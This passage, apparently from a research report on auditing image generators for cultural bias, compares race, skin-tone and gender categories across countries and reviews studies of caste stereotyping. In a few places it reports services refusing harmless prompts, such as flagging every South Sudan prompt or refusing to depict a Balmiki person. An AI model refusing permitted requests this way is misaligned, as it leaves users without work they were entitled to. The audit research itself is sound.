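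Urman and colleagues note that refusal rates were often high for non-democratic countries, but Taiwan is a democracy, so type of government can't fully explain the pattern. The test also can't show whether the language or the place triggered the refusals. GPT Image 1.5 refused less often and without a strong skew, and Imagen 4 refused nothing, so the pattern isn't inevitable.

DALL-E 3 returned results for 8,808 of the 8,960 prompts, so the missing ones had little effect on the overall scores. But for a user who wanted a picture of a Taiwanese politician, a refusal may matter more than a stereotyped background. Services can also refuse harmless prompts. Alsudais had to leave out South Sudan because the service flagged every prompt that named it, although the prompts were only about cooking and soccer.

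### Access to revised prompts

Auditors can study revised prompts only if companies provide them. Urman and colleagues planned to include xAI's image generator, but around March 2026 its interface began returning an empty field instead of the revised text, so their results cover only OpenAI and Google. Another test is harder to repeat because Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 from its Azure service the same month. Azure customers had been able to read the model's revised prompts but could not turn revision off.

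Google gives developers more control over revision, which is on by default for Imagen 4 but can be disabled with a single setting, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*. This documentation contradicts Urman and colleagues, who described the step as outside their control. An auditor could send the same prompts to Imagen 4 with and without revision to measure its effect in a commercial system, instead of using an open model as a substitute. Google warns that image quality may suffer without revision, so the auditor would also need to check that the pictures still showed what the prompt requested. The service returns the revised text only when the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, so an auditor could see how it revised "a living room in Italy" but not how it revised a longer, more detailed request.

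The same question arises for video, since Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes a similar switch for the company's video generator.

Auditors of newer systems may need more than a copy of the revised prompt. OpenAI's newer developer guide, also titled *Image generation*, describes a "complexity" setting in GPT-Image-2.6, a successor to GPT Image 1.5. The setting controls how much the image model plans before it draws, and it is high by default. If the model adds a chalet during that planning, the revised prompt won't show where it came from.

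## Can US categories of race and gender be used in other countries?

A classifier trained on US categories will assign one of them to any face, even if nobody in the country shown uses that category. The resulting percentages look the same whether or not the categories mean anything there, so an audit of several countries has to test whether its categories of race and gender apply in each country before using them to count people.

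### Race categories in three countries

The table sets FairFace's seven labels beside official categories in the United States, Brazil and South Africa, with population shares from the 2022 censuses.

| System | Categories |
|---|---|
| FairFace | White, Black, Latino, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian, Middle Eastern |
| US federal standard of 2024 | White, Black or African American, Hispanic or Latino, Asian, Middle Eastern or North African, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
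| Brazil | Brown (45.3%), White (43.5%), Black (10.2%), Indigenous (0.8%), Asian (0.4%) |
| South Africa | Black African (81.4%), Coloured (8.2%), White (7.3%), Indian/Asian (2.7%) |

The US list comes from *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that sets the standard. The Brazilian shares come from the *2022 Census* by IBGE, the national statistics office, and the South African shares come from BusinessLIVE (2023).

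Kärkkäinen and Joo based FairFace's race categories on the US Census Bureau's list. They split categories where they thought groups looked clearly distinct, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few photographs of them. They also treated Latino as a race that viewers can judge from a face, although US statistics at the time counted it as an ethnicity that people of any race could have. The classifier's low accuracy on Latino faces casts doubt on that decision.

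FairFace has no label for Brazil's largest racial group. About 92.1 million Brazilians described themselves in the census as brown, which Newsday explains as biracial. FairFace would have to divide them among White, Black, Latino and perhaps other labels. "Latino" could apply to almost everyone in Brazil, and the census doesn't use it. If an audit found that 60% of a generator's Brazilian figures were Latino, that figure wouldn't show whether the pictures favored white Brazilians over brown and Black ones.

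In South Africa, "Coloured" is the official name for a group of mostly mixed ancestry, though many Americans consider the word an insult. FairFace has no equivalent category, and it splits South Africa's single Indian/Asian group into three. The South African groups matter for research on inequality. According to Stats SA's *Census 2022 Population Count Results* (2023), black African and Coloured people enroll in post-school education at rates below the national average of 11.5%, while Indian/Asian and white people enroll at rates well above it. An auditor checking whether a generator's pictures of students reflect that gap would need the same four groups.

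### How a category can change at a border

The racial category of a woman with one Black parent and one white parent can depend on which options are available. In a Brazilian census she would probably choose "brown". In South Africa she might choose "Coloured", but she might not, because the name also refers to communities with their own history. On a US form she can mark both Black and White, though a stranger may see her as Black. FairFace must give her a single label.

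A person's category can also change over time within one country. An American with Egyptian parents counted as White under the 1997 US standard but counts as Middle Eastern or North African under the 2024 revision.

### The US categories keep changing

The US federal standard for race and ethnicity data dates from 1977, when the government needed consistent data to enforce civil rights laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), it began with four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and a separate choice between Hispanic and non-Hispanic origin. In 1997 the Office of Management and Budget split the Asian and Pacific Islander category in two. The 2024 revision merged the race and ethnicity questions into one and gave Middle Eastern and North African people, previously counted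 as White, their own category.

The old separate questions on race and ethnicity did not suit many respondents. OMB (2024) reported that 43.5% of people who identified as Hispanic or Latino in the 2020 census, over 23 million, either gave no race or were classified only as "Some Other Race". An earlier Census Bureau test covering 1.2 million homes found that a combined race and ethnicity question drastically reduced "Some Other Race" answers among Hispanic respondents.

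The new categories have problems too. In the same test, most people who identified as Armenian, Somali or Sudanese did not choose "Middle Eastern or North African" when the form offered it. Some commenters feared that a combined question would hide Afro-Latinos, who are both Black and Latino. Their numbers did not drop significantly in the large test, but in interviews with fewer people, about half of the Afro-Latino participants selected only "Hispanic or Latino", although they had chosen both categories when they were recruited.

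The revision may never take full effect. According to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), OMB has postponed the deadline for agencies to comply until September 2029, and the Census Bureau halted plans to update its largest survey in 2027. In September 2026 the Trump administration proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, although every US census since 1790 has covered them. The Bureau must send Congress its list of topics by April 1, 2027, according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026).

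For now, some US agencies use the new categories and others the old ones, so "US census categories" no longer precisely describes an audit's labels. The version affects the results. FairFace separates Middle Eastern from White faces, but the 2020 census counted both as White. An auditor who compares FairFace's White share with the census figure for White people will therefore understate how white the images are, unless they first add the two FairFace groups together.

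### The same label in different datasets

Researchers may sort faces differently even when they use the same list of categories. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, compared FairFace with three other face datasets that use the labels Black, White, Asian and Indian or South Asian. They trained a classifier on each dataset, expecting it to learn how that dataset's annotators assigned race, and tested it on the others.

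On average, every classifier did worse on the other datasets than on its own, although two scored slightly higher on some of the others. The one trained on a dataset called BFW matched 90.3% of BFW's labels but only 64.1% of FairFace's. FairFace's classifier dropped less, from 85.7% on its own dataset to an average of 81.0% on the others. These figures are all far above the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common groups, so the datasets' racial categories have a common core.

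The disagreements could arise because annotators followed different rules or because the datasets contained different faces. To find out, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset generally agreed with each other more than the four classifiers trained on full datasets did, which suggests that the annotators followed different rules. But the average gain in agreement was only 3% to 9%, and parts of one dataset share sources of photographs, so some of the difference may still come from the faces.

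The researchers then collected photographs of eight ethnic groups and measured how far the four classifiers agreed about them, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement:

| Ethnic group | Agreement on race |
|---|---|
| Korean | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 0.47 |
| Balochi (from western South Asia) | 0.35 |

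With only 27 to 49 faces per group, the exact values are uncertain, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is large. Black had been the most consistent category across the datasets. The low agreement on Ethiopians suggests that it was consistent because the datasets included a narrow selection of Black faces, rather than because the category is naturally clear. In an audit, a generator that drew more Ethiopian-looking people could therefore appear to draw more Black people or fewer, depending on the classifier.

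The way Kärkkäinen and Joo cleaned FairFace's labels probably makes ambiguous faces harder to classify. If three online workers gave three different answers for a face, the researchers asked three more, and they discarded the face if those workers could not agree either. They also trained a model on the first set of labels and rechecked by hand only the faces on which it disagreed with the workers. Both steps reduce careless errors, but they also remove many ambiguous faces, so the classifier was trained on few of the people whom its categories fit worst.

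Researchers still use FairFace because it has advantages over the alternatives. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of how vision-language models associate faces with healthcare jobs, used it because it is balanced across groups and distinguishes East Asian, Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern faces. However, FairFace's low accuracy on Southeast Asian faces shows that having more labels doesn't make these distinctions reliable.

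### Identity, appearance, ancestry and skin tone

Some of the confusion comes from using the word "race" for several things:

| What is measured | Who or what determines it | Available for a generated figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identified race | The person's own answer | No |
| Perceived race | A viewer's judgment | Yes, but it varies with the viewer |
| Ancestry | Family history or genes | No |
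| Skin tone | A viewer's judgment or a color measurement | Yes, but it varies with the lighting |

US policy on how to determine a person's race has changed. Under the 1977 standard, officials were to classify a person of mixed race in the category that best reflected how the community saw that person. Since 1997 the government has preferred people's own answers, except where observation is more practical.

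Modern censuses mostly record self-identified race, but an audit of generated images can only record perceived race. When an auditor compares the two, part of any difference may come from how race was recorded. For example, a Brazilian who identifies as brown, and is counted that way in the census, might look white to one viewer and Black to another.

The setting of a picture can also influence perceived race. Khan and Fu cite research in which people used signs of education to judge someone's race, and point out that clothing can suggest education. If a viewer sees a man in a judge's robe as whiter than the same man in overalls, an audit of occupations would record a racial difference that the generator did not draw. This problem affects human judges and vision-language models that see the whole picture, while classifiers that receive only a cropped face partly avoid it.

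### Skin-tone scales

Using skin tone seems to avoid the problem of national categories, since every figure has one and auditors don't have to decide who counts as Latino or White. People are also treated unequally according to skin tone, within racial groups as well as between them, which is called colorism. If a generator drew rich Indians with light skin and poor Indians with dark skin, auditors who recorded only race would label all of them Indian and find no difference.

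Dermatologists devised the Fitzpatrick scale, the oldest skin tone scale in common use, to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It originally had four types. Two darker types came later, but critics still consider it skewed towards light skin. The von Luschan chart has 36 shades, more than most people can tell apart in a photograph. The Monk Skin Tone scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, is a compromise with ten shades, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

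Software can also calculate skin color from the pixels. This method is inexpensive and repeatable, but its results also depend on the lighting in the picture. The problem is worse with generated portraits because the generator creates the lighting too. If it gives miners a dim background and dentists a bright one, a pixel measurement may show a difference in skin tone where a human viewer would see only a difference in lighting.

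### Ratings from different countries

In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) tested whether people in different countries apply the Monk scale the same way. They photographed 19 people under varied lighting and had Monk, a co-author, assign each person the intended shade. Five professional photographers in India and five in the United States then rated one well-lit and one badly lit picture of nearly every person.

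The Indian photographers and the Americans mostly agreed, with significant differences for only three images. For one person, however, the Indian photographers mostly chose shades 3 to 5 and the Americans 5 to 7. Many audits call shades 1 to 5 of the Monk scale light and 6 to 10 dark. Under that rule, the Indian group would have classified the person as light, while many of the Americans would have chosen dark.

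A larger test used trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, with five people from each country rating every image. Ratings were highly consistent within each country but differed significantly between countries. They also differed significantly between countries for 86,809 faces in ordinary photographs. Even a tiny difference can be statistically significant in a sample that large, so this second result confirms that ratings differ by country but does not show that they differ by much.

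The median rating from all five countries combined was within one shade of Monk's own for 18 of the 19 people. Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend at least ten ratings per image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. They also suggest using annotators from the region where people will use a system, if that region is known. The study did not test whether the language of the instructions affected the ratings, so an audit in several languages would have to check this.

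### How income changes skin tone

*Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, March 2026) used the Monk scale to test three commercial generators for colorism. The study took 210 occupations from an international list and replaced some titles with local ones, such as "boda boda driver" for East African motorcycle taxi drivers. For each occupation, the researchers requested an identity-card portrait of someone "from a high income family" and another of someone "from a low income family". A stricter version of each prompt also required a plain background, a neutral expression and no makeup.

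The design gave each generator 840 prompts, and the study reports 2,515 usable portraits out of 2,520. (It also lists 15 exclusions, which would leave 2,505, but the difference is too small to affect the results.) OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model, rated the skin tone in every portrait. Shades 1 to 5 count as light:

| Generator | Average shade, high income | Average shade, low income | Light skin, high income | Light skin, low income |
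|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 100.0% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 97.9% | 59.7% |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 91.4% | 65.0% |

All three generators drew poorer people with darker skin. In GPT-5 Image Mini, the gap of 1.6 shades was 1.8 times the typical spread of shades within each income group, which is a very large effect. The choice of jobs can't explain the gap, because each occupation appeared equally often with both incomes. The table also shows that dark-skinned people from high-income families were almost completely absent, which is a second bias even without comparing the income groups.

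The stricter prompts reduced the gap in every generator, for example from 0.95 to 0.64 shades in Grok, but the reductions were small enough to be due to chance. Lighting and background are therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

The model used to rate skin tone is a greater concern. On Schumann and colleagues' photographs, GPT-5 mini was off by an average of 0.93 shades, while 60 visitors to university buildings in Munich were off by 1.46. It was more accurate than untrained people in one German city, but it may not be more accurate than a trained international panel. If the model tends to rate skin as darker on people who look poor, some of the gap could come from the ratings rather than the pictures. Maurya and colleagues tested the model only on photographs of real people and acknowledge that it may behave differently on generated ones. Having people from several countries rate a sample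 of the portraits, without knowing the prompts, would show whether the ratings contribute to the gap.

All the prompts were in English. According to the study, a Hindi prompt about social position might also bring in caste, so the gap may be a different size in other languages.

### What skin tone leaves out

A one-dimensional skin tone scale cannot represent religion, ethnicity, language or caste. A Catholic and a Protestant from Belfast can have the same skin tone, as can a Yoruba and an Igbo Nigerian, though the religious or ethnic difference may matter greatly in their societies. Kärkkäinen and Joo chose race labels over skin color partly for this reason. In their data, measured skin color did not separate East Asian from White faces.

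A generator could draw only Han Chinese people for prompts about China, or only Hindus for prompts about India, and still produce a wide range of skin tones. Auditors can detect this erasure only by looking for specific groups, usually through names, dress, places of worship or other details that local judges can recognize. These details have limits, because many members of religious or ethnic minorities wear nothing that identifies them.

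### Two labels for gender

For gender, most automated audits offer even fewer options. Smith and colleagues describe equal shares of two genders as the typical standard. FairFace labels faces as male or female, and in its developers' tests its accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between men and women and between White and non-White faces. This was an improvement on earlier classifiers, which had made far more errors on women. But online workers chose the test labels from the same two options, so the test cannot show how the classifier treats people whom neither option fits.

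Viewers and classifiers infer gender partly from hair, makeup and clothing, whose meaning varies by place. Many Sikh men never cut their hair. In parts of East Africa, schoolgirls commonly have closely cropped hair. Men wear wrapped skirts in Myanmar, southern India and much of the Pacific. A classifier trained mostly on photographs from other societies may mislabel these people, and the errors would be concentrated in particular countries instead of cancelling out. An apparent difference between two countries in the share of women could then result from differences in hairstyles.

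An auditor can reduce the problem by labeling what is visible, using options such as feminine, masculine, and mixed or unclear, with instructions that local annotators have checked. If 10 of 100 figures are ambiguous, a two-label classifier will assign them to men or women without the reader knowing. Counting them separately shows how much of the result would depend on guesses. These labels still describe only presentation, and as Dong and Wang argue, they can't support conclusions about how a generator treats transgender or nonbinary people.

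### Gender identities outside Western terms

Some societies have long recognized gender identities that English words describe poorly. Hijras are a South Asian community, mostly of people assigned male at birth who live in a feminine or distinct third role. India, Pakistan and Bangladesh legally recognize a third gender. Muxes belong to the Zapotec people of southern Mexico. Fa'afafine is a Samoan term meaning roughly "in the manner of a woman". Some hijras, muxes and fa'afafine also call themselves transgender, while others reject the word because it leaves out the social role, community or tradition that is part of their identity.

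Adding "transgender" or "nonbinary" to a classifier would not solve this. Nobody can see from a portrait whether someone is a muxe, and a classifier trained to do so would have to rely on stereotypes. An audit can instead name the identity in the prompt and ask people who share it to judge the pictures. Translating the term is not enough, because "hijra" in a Hindi prompt and "transgender woman" in the English version describe different people.

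Research on image generators began with mostly Western terms. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) compared the pictures three early generators made from prompts naming cisgender and non-cisgender identities. The models drew some non-cisgender people as less human, more stereotyped and more sexualized. Those models are now obsolete, so the finding is mainly of historical interest, but the researchers also asked non-cisgender people what they wanted. Simple filters that block such prompts prevent offensive pictures of a group by removing the group entirely. Most respondents rejected these filters and preferred better training data, community involvement and more control over the result.

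Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) extended the question to nationality in *I Don't See Myself Represented Here at All*. They collected responses to Stable Diffusion's pictures from 133 online workers and interviewed 14 people of different genders and countries. Many participants found the pictures for "a person" far from what they had expected, and people from marginalized groups said the pictures stereotyped them in wrong and often dehumanizing ways. An audit that only counts men and women would miss those complaints. The 14 interviews can reveal kinds of harm but not how common they are in any country.

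### Using common and local categories together

Common categories let auditors compare results between countries. If every country has its own labels, an auditor can't tell whether a generator favors light-skinned people more in Brazil than in South Africa. OMB gives comparability as a main purpose of the US standard, and the same reasoning applies to international comparisons.

Local categories make the results valid in the sense that they describe groups that exist in the country and affect people's lives there, but they are not neutral. South Africa's population groups, for example, go back to apartheid law, and a national list may leave out minorities that the government prefers not to count.

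An invented example shows what can go wrong when an auditor relies on common categories alone. Suppose that a generator produces 100 pictures of Brazilians, and that FairFace and a panel of Brazilian annotators label the same pictures:

| | White | Brown | Black | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 45 | – | 5 | 50 |
| Brazilian annotators | 70 | 25 | 5 | – |
| 2022 census (%) | 43.5 | 45.3 | 10.2 | – |

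The share of white people is almost exactly right according to FairFace, but more than 26 percentage points too high according to the Brazilian panel. FairFace hides this surplus by labeling 25 white and 25 brown Brazilians as Latino. No formula could recover the Brazilian labels from FairFace's, because its Latino label covers both groups.

An auditor comparing two countries has to label the pictures twice, once with each country's categories, because the categories overlap instead of fitting inside one another. Brazil's "brown," for example, is not a subdivision of any US group. US statistical agencies avoid double labeling at home by collecting detailed groups, such as Lebanese or Egyptian, that add up to the broader ones, but this approach fails between countries whose categories overlap.

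Skin tone and visible gender presentation are the best candidates for the common labels, since they don't depend on a national list of categories. Schumann and colleagues' two recommendations about annotators can both be followed. The same international panel can rate skin tone for every country, so that a difference between Brazil and South Africa doesn't come from using different annotators. Annotators from each country can then apply the local categories, including an option for figures they can't place.

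The main obstacle is cost. At ten ratings per image, 1,000 pictures from each of five countries would need 50,000 ratings for skin tone alone, before any local labeling. It would be cheaper to have software rate every picture and people check a random sample from each country. The sample would also provide the data to correct the software's errors. The auditor should choose the local categories before seeing the pictures and publish both sets of labels. Otherwise, the auditor could easily report only the set that makes a generator look better or worse.

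## What does an audit miss if it does not test for caste?

Caste is a social rank that people inherit and cannot change. In the traditional Hindu order, Brahmins (priests) come first, followed by Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (laborers). Below all four are Dalits, whom higher castes treated as "untouchable" and confined to work such as cleaning sewers. Adivasis, India's Indigenous peoples, also fall outside the four ranks. These broad classes contain thousands of local castes, whose standing varies by region, and most people marry within their own. The system is rooted in Hindu scripture, but South Asian Muslims and Christians have caste divisions too, and emigrants have taken them abroad. In 2023 Seattle became the first US city to ban caste discrimination.

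Strangers often infer caste from a surname. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, reports that language models also make such connections. They portrayed people with upper-caste surnames such as Sharma and Iyer as engineers and professors, and linked Dalit names to dirt and danger. But a surname is an imperfect signal, because several castes may share one and some Indians don't use one.

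An audit can't detect any of this with race labels, because FairFace puts Brahmins and Dalits in a single category, "Indian". Skin tone doesn't help much either. It varies within every caste and between regions, so a Brahmin from the south may be darker than a Dalit from the north.

The usual method of generating images and then labeling the people in them also fails, because nobody can tell caste from a face. The auditor has to put a caste cue in the prompt and record how the image changes.

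### Naming the caste

The most direct way to test for caste is to name it in the prompt. In *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a front-facing image of a person from India", then added a caste, as in "a Dalit person from India". A second set of prompts ended with "at work". Ghosh generated 100 images for each of 18 prompts in January 2024 and used CLIP to score how closely each set resembled the one with no caste named, with 1 meaning identical images.

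| Caste named in the prompt | Similarity to the default, portrait | Similarity to the default, at work |
|---|---|---|
| High-caste | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Brahmin | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Kshatriya | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Vaishya | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Low-caste | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Shudra | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Adivasi | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Dalit | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Ghosh concludes that the model's default Indian is high-caste. This fits a pattern that scholars call "castelessness", in which privileged people seem to have no caste and only the oppressed are marked by it. But the scores could also be high because the model learned little about the word "Brahmin", in which case adding it would barely change the picture, whatever caste the default figure seemed to have. Repeating the test with a meaningless word in place of "Brahmin" would help distinguish the two explanations. The scores also need a baseline of how similar the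 default images are to one another.

The pictures of oppressed castes are stronger evidence, because naming the caste clearly changed the images. When the prompt named no caste or a high caste, about four in five people "at work" sat at a desk or on a chair, typing or writing. None of the 400 images of oppressed castes at work showed anyone doing so. The people in them carried bricks, swept streets or worked in fields. Ghosh found no one in a collared shirt in any of the 800 images of oppressed castes. Many Dalits and Adivasis do work on farms, but a model that reflected the population would also show some as teachers and clerks.

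The lowest score in the table, 0.37 for "Dalit", partly measures the difference between a crowd and a portrait, so it can't serve as a measure of how severe the prejudice is. Although the prompt asked for one person, 81% of the "Dalit" images showed a crowd, apparently at a protest, and 81% contained blue, the color of the Dalit movement. Ghosh mentions rallies for India's 2024 election as a possible source, but the model dates from 2022. A likelier explanation is that captions mention someone's caste mainly when it is the subject of the news. The caption on a photograph of a Dalit engineer at a desk would probably say "engineer" and leave out caste.

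### GPT-5 and Sora

In October 2025, MIT Technology Review applied the same method to newer systems in *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*. In the text test, GPT-5 had to complete 105 sentences with a caste, such as "The sewage cleaner is ___". It gave the stereotyped answer in 80 of them, or 76%.

For the visual test, the reporters combined five caste names with the words "person", "job", "house" and "behavior", and examined 400 images and 200 videos from OpenAI's generator Sora. The prompt "a Brahmin job" produced light-skinned priests in white, while "a Dalit job" produced dark-skinned men in stained clothes, holding brooms or standing in manholes. Some pictures for "a Dalit behavior" showed animals, including dalmatians. The similar spelling may explain the breed, but the pictures are still insulting because others have long compared Dalits to animals. OpenAI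 did not answer questions about the findings and referred the reporters to its published information about Sora.

The job pictures are hard to interpret because the prompt "a Dalit job" presupposes that some jobs are specific to Dalits. Almost any picture that follows it will therefore be a stereotype. Ghosh's prompt, "a Dalit person from India, at work", allows any job, including accountant.

GPT-5's choice between caste names doesn't show what an image model will draw, but it does matter where a language model revises the prompt. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues found in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* that GPT-4 Turbo over-represented dominant castes and religions across more than 7,200 stories. If a similar model expanded "an Indian wedding" into a detailed prompt, it could leave out other castes and religions before the image model began.

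Naming a caste in a prompt can also trigger a system's safeguards. In a later study, some models refused to depict a person of the Balmiki caste, a Dalit group. They complied after repeated requests, but described the person as "dignified" or "respectful". An audit that names castes directly may therefore measure the safeguards, while users who type only a person's name see the associations the model has learned.

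### Sixteen names, alone and in pairs

*Beyond Categories of Caste* (Singh, Das and colleagues, 2026) used names instead of caste labels. The 16 names fell into four groups: upper-caste names, lower-caste names, names with surnames found in both, and names without a surname. Some were Muslim or Christian names. The prompts placed people with these names in six everyday situations: eating, studying, working, praying, living in a neighborhood and living abroad.

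Each setting had one prompt for a single person and two for a pair. Sixteen names form 120 different pairs, so Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated 6 × (16 + 2 × 120) = 1,536 images in December 2025. Only 96 of them show one named person.

The single pictures resembled the earlier findings. In a neighborhood scene, a woman with an upper-caste name smiled on a clean street, while a man with a lower-caste name held a broom on a dirty one. The pairs added who shares a space with whom, and who takes the leading role:

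| Activity | People named | What the picture showed |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | Upper-caste Hindu and upper-caste Muslim | Both at the same table |
| Eating | The same Hindu and a lower-caste Muslim | The Hindu in a clean home, the Muslim at a table outside a restaurant |
| Eating | The same Hindu and another lower-caste person | The Hindu at home, the other in a village shack |
| Praying | A person without a surname and a lower-caste person | The person without a surname leading the prayer, the other sitting to the side |

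The first two rows are the most informative because both pair the same Hindu woman with a Muslim companion, so religion alone can't explain why only one companion shares her table. Separate portraits of each person eating could show differences in food or furniture, but not who sits apart from whom.

In other pairs, caste appeared in the surroundings. In one, the lower-caste man was cleaning, and a banner behind him read "Bhangi Colony". Bhangi is the name of a Dalit caste traditionally forced into sanitation work, and many people use it as an insult. Hindu gods also appeared in the background of homes, schools and workplaces when the prompt had not mentioned religion.

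### Caste as a relation

Singh and colleagues argue that earlier audits treated caste as a category that labels each person separately. They see it as a relation in which people have a rank only in comparison with others and enforce that rank through rules about contact. For example, families in India rarely employ lower-caste household workers to look after children and may bar them from the kitchen, while upper-caste workers don't clean the bathroom. A list of each worker's attributes would omit these rules.

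The researchers call the underlying moral order "Brahmanical normativity", meaning that upper-caste ideas of purity and worth pass as normal. They therefore examine the privileged figures as closely as the oppressed ones. They ask why a generator never shows a Brahmin cleaning a toilet, a question they would miss if they used upper-caste pictures only as the baseline.

Singh and colleagues also respond to the objection that such pictures merely reflect reality. According to the news report they cite, 77% of India's manual scavengers, who remove human waste by hand, are Dalits (the study says "manual laborers"). The researchers reply that a picture presents this as a trait of Dalits and hides the discrimination that caused it. The figure also doesn't justify giving a Dalit man a broom, because it is the share of scavengers who are Dalit. For a prompt with a Dalit name, the relevant figure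 is the share of Dalits who are scavengers, which is tiny.

### How strong is the evidence from pairs?

The study shows that a current commercial model can produce segregated scenes from names alone, but not how often it does so, because Singh and colleagues report no counts for their main findings. The first author wrote detailed notes on only a subset of the images. Three of the researchers then discussed what the images meant, knowing which names had produced them.

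Some of the researchers' interpretations would be hard to disprove. When the model showed a person without a surname with a fruit basket or a fishing net, they took it as a judgment about what that person is useful for. When it showed another such person just standing in clean clothes, they took that as a judgment of worth too. If both results count as evidence of a caste order, no picture of people with these names could count against it.

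The prompts may have caused some of the separation. Several asked for people in "their respective" localities or schools, which encourages the model to show two scenes. The published examples for eating told the model to assign each person a type of food from three traditional Hindu classes, which run from pure to impure, so the prompts themselves introduced a ranking. That wording doesn't explain the whole contrast in the table, since the examples with the shared table and the village shack both used it. But chance could explain the contrast, because there was only one image per combination.

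It can also be hard to tell which person in an image has which name. Some prompts placed one name on the left and the other on the right, but the published examples for eating and praying did not. If two people of the same sex pray together, the picture may not show which name belongs to the leader. The study's text and captions are also inconsistent about who appears in several of the prayer scenes.

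Singh and colleagues acknowledge that names are a kind of category, and suggest testing prompts without them. They withheld their list of names to protect people who have them, which is a good reason, but it prevents others from repeating the study exactly. They dropped DALL-E because of its price. At the prices they quote, the Gemini images cost about $60 in total and a DALL-E set would have added about $123, so many teams could have afforded to generate ten images per combination, though interpreting over 15,000 pictures would have been much harder.

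### Counting what happens between people

A test of relations between people can still produce a numerical score. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) asked DALL-E 3 for pictures of two people, one in a stereotypically male job and one in a stereotypically female job. Human annotators labeled the perceived gender of each figure. The score is the percentage of figures that match the stereotype minus the percentage that contradict it, so 0 means an even balance and 100 means every figure matches.

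| | One person per image | Two people per image |
|---|---|---|
| Score, all jobs | 10 | 47 |
| Men among figures in stereotypically male jobs | 35% | 75% |
| Women among figures in stereotypically female jobs | 75% | 73% |

DALL-E 3 drew a woman about two-thirds of the time when asked for one person in a typically male job. When the same kind of job appeared next to a typically female one, it drew a man in the typically male job three-quarters of the time. An audit of single portraits would have found that the model overcorrected the male stereotype and missed that the stereotype returned when the two jobs appeared together. The single-person figures come from only three images per job, but the reversal is large.

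The same calculation would work for caste. An auditor could ask for two people at a temple, "one of them leading the prayer", with an upper-caste name on the left and a lower-caste name on the right, then swap the positions. If the upper-caste person leads in 80 of 100 pictures and the lower-caste person in 20, the score is 80 − 20 = 60. Singh and colleagues had only 16 pictures for this prompt, one for each pair of upper-caste and lower-caste names, so even a careful count would have had a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

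Fixing the positions is essential, and other auditors have adopted it. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark of 47,040 prompts, includes social relations and uses phrases such as "at left" to tie each identity to a role. Such tests are still uncommon. *EmergencyBias* (2026) notes that most audits examine who appears and how they look, and few study how different groups act, react and fill roles.

Counting also has a weakness, because someone must decide in advance what to count. An image of two people at separate tables might show strangers in a café or a family enforcing untouchability. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) distinguishes the objects visible in a picture from the social signals they carry, and argues that only people from the community can define those signals. Close reading like Singh and colleagues' is therefore a good way to discover what to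 measure. Annotators who don't know the names can then measure it in a new and larger set of images.

### Tribe, sect and region

Other societies also have inherited ranks. Ghosh mentions Bali's four-level caste system and the Osu, a hereditary group in Nigeria whom others shunned, and compares China's household registration system to caste. In many more countries, the important divisions are between ethnic groups, sects or regions. An audit that only compares countries can't detect these divisions. In a newer version of his study, Alsudais compared images of 206 nationalities from DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Traditional clothing appeared in 28.4% of the images, disproportionately in those of people from sub-Saharan Africa and from the Middle East and North Africa. This result can't show whether the models usually depict "a Nigerian" as Yoruba, Igbo or Hausa.

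There is little evidence on how image generators depict groups within countries. One example concerning tribe comes from Ghosh's portraits of Adivasi people, to which the model added face paint, bright neckwear and mud huts. Research on text models suggests other stereotypes to look for. *SAFARI* (2026) collected stereotypes with the help of communities in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria. These stereotypes linked witchcraft mainly to the Ewe in Ghana and the Kisii and Kamba in Kenya, and money mainly to the Kikuyu in Kenya and the Igbo in Nigeria. An image auditor could test for the money stereotype by prompting for a scene between a landlord and a tenant, one Kikuyu and the other Kamba, and counting how often the model makes each the landlord.

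The language of the prompt could change how often a model endorsed stereotypes. All six models that *SAFARI* compared across languages endorsed stereotypes about Nigerians more often in Hausa than in English, and stereotypes about Ghanaians more often in Akan. Claude Opus 4.5's rate for Nigeria rose from 15.8% in English to 30.2% in Hausa. For Kenya, five of the six models had slightly lower rates in Swahili. An English test of local groups could therefore understate stereotyping in one country and overstate it in another.

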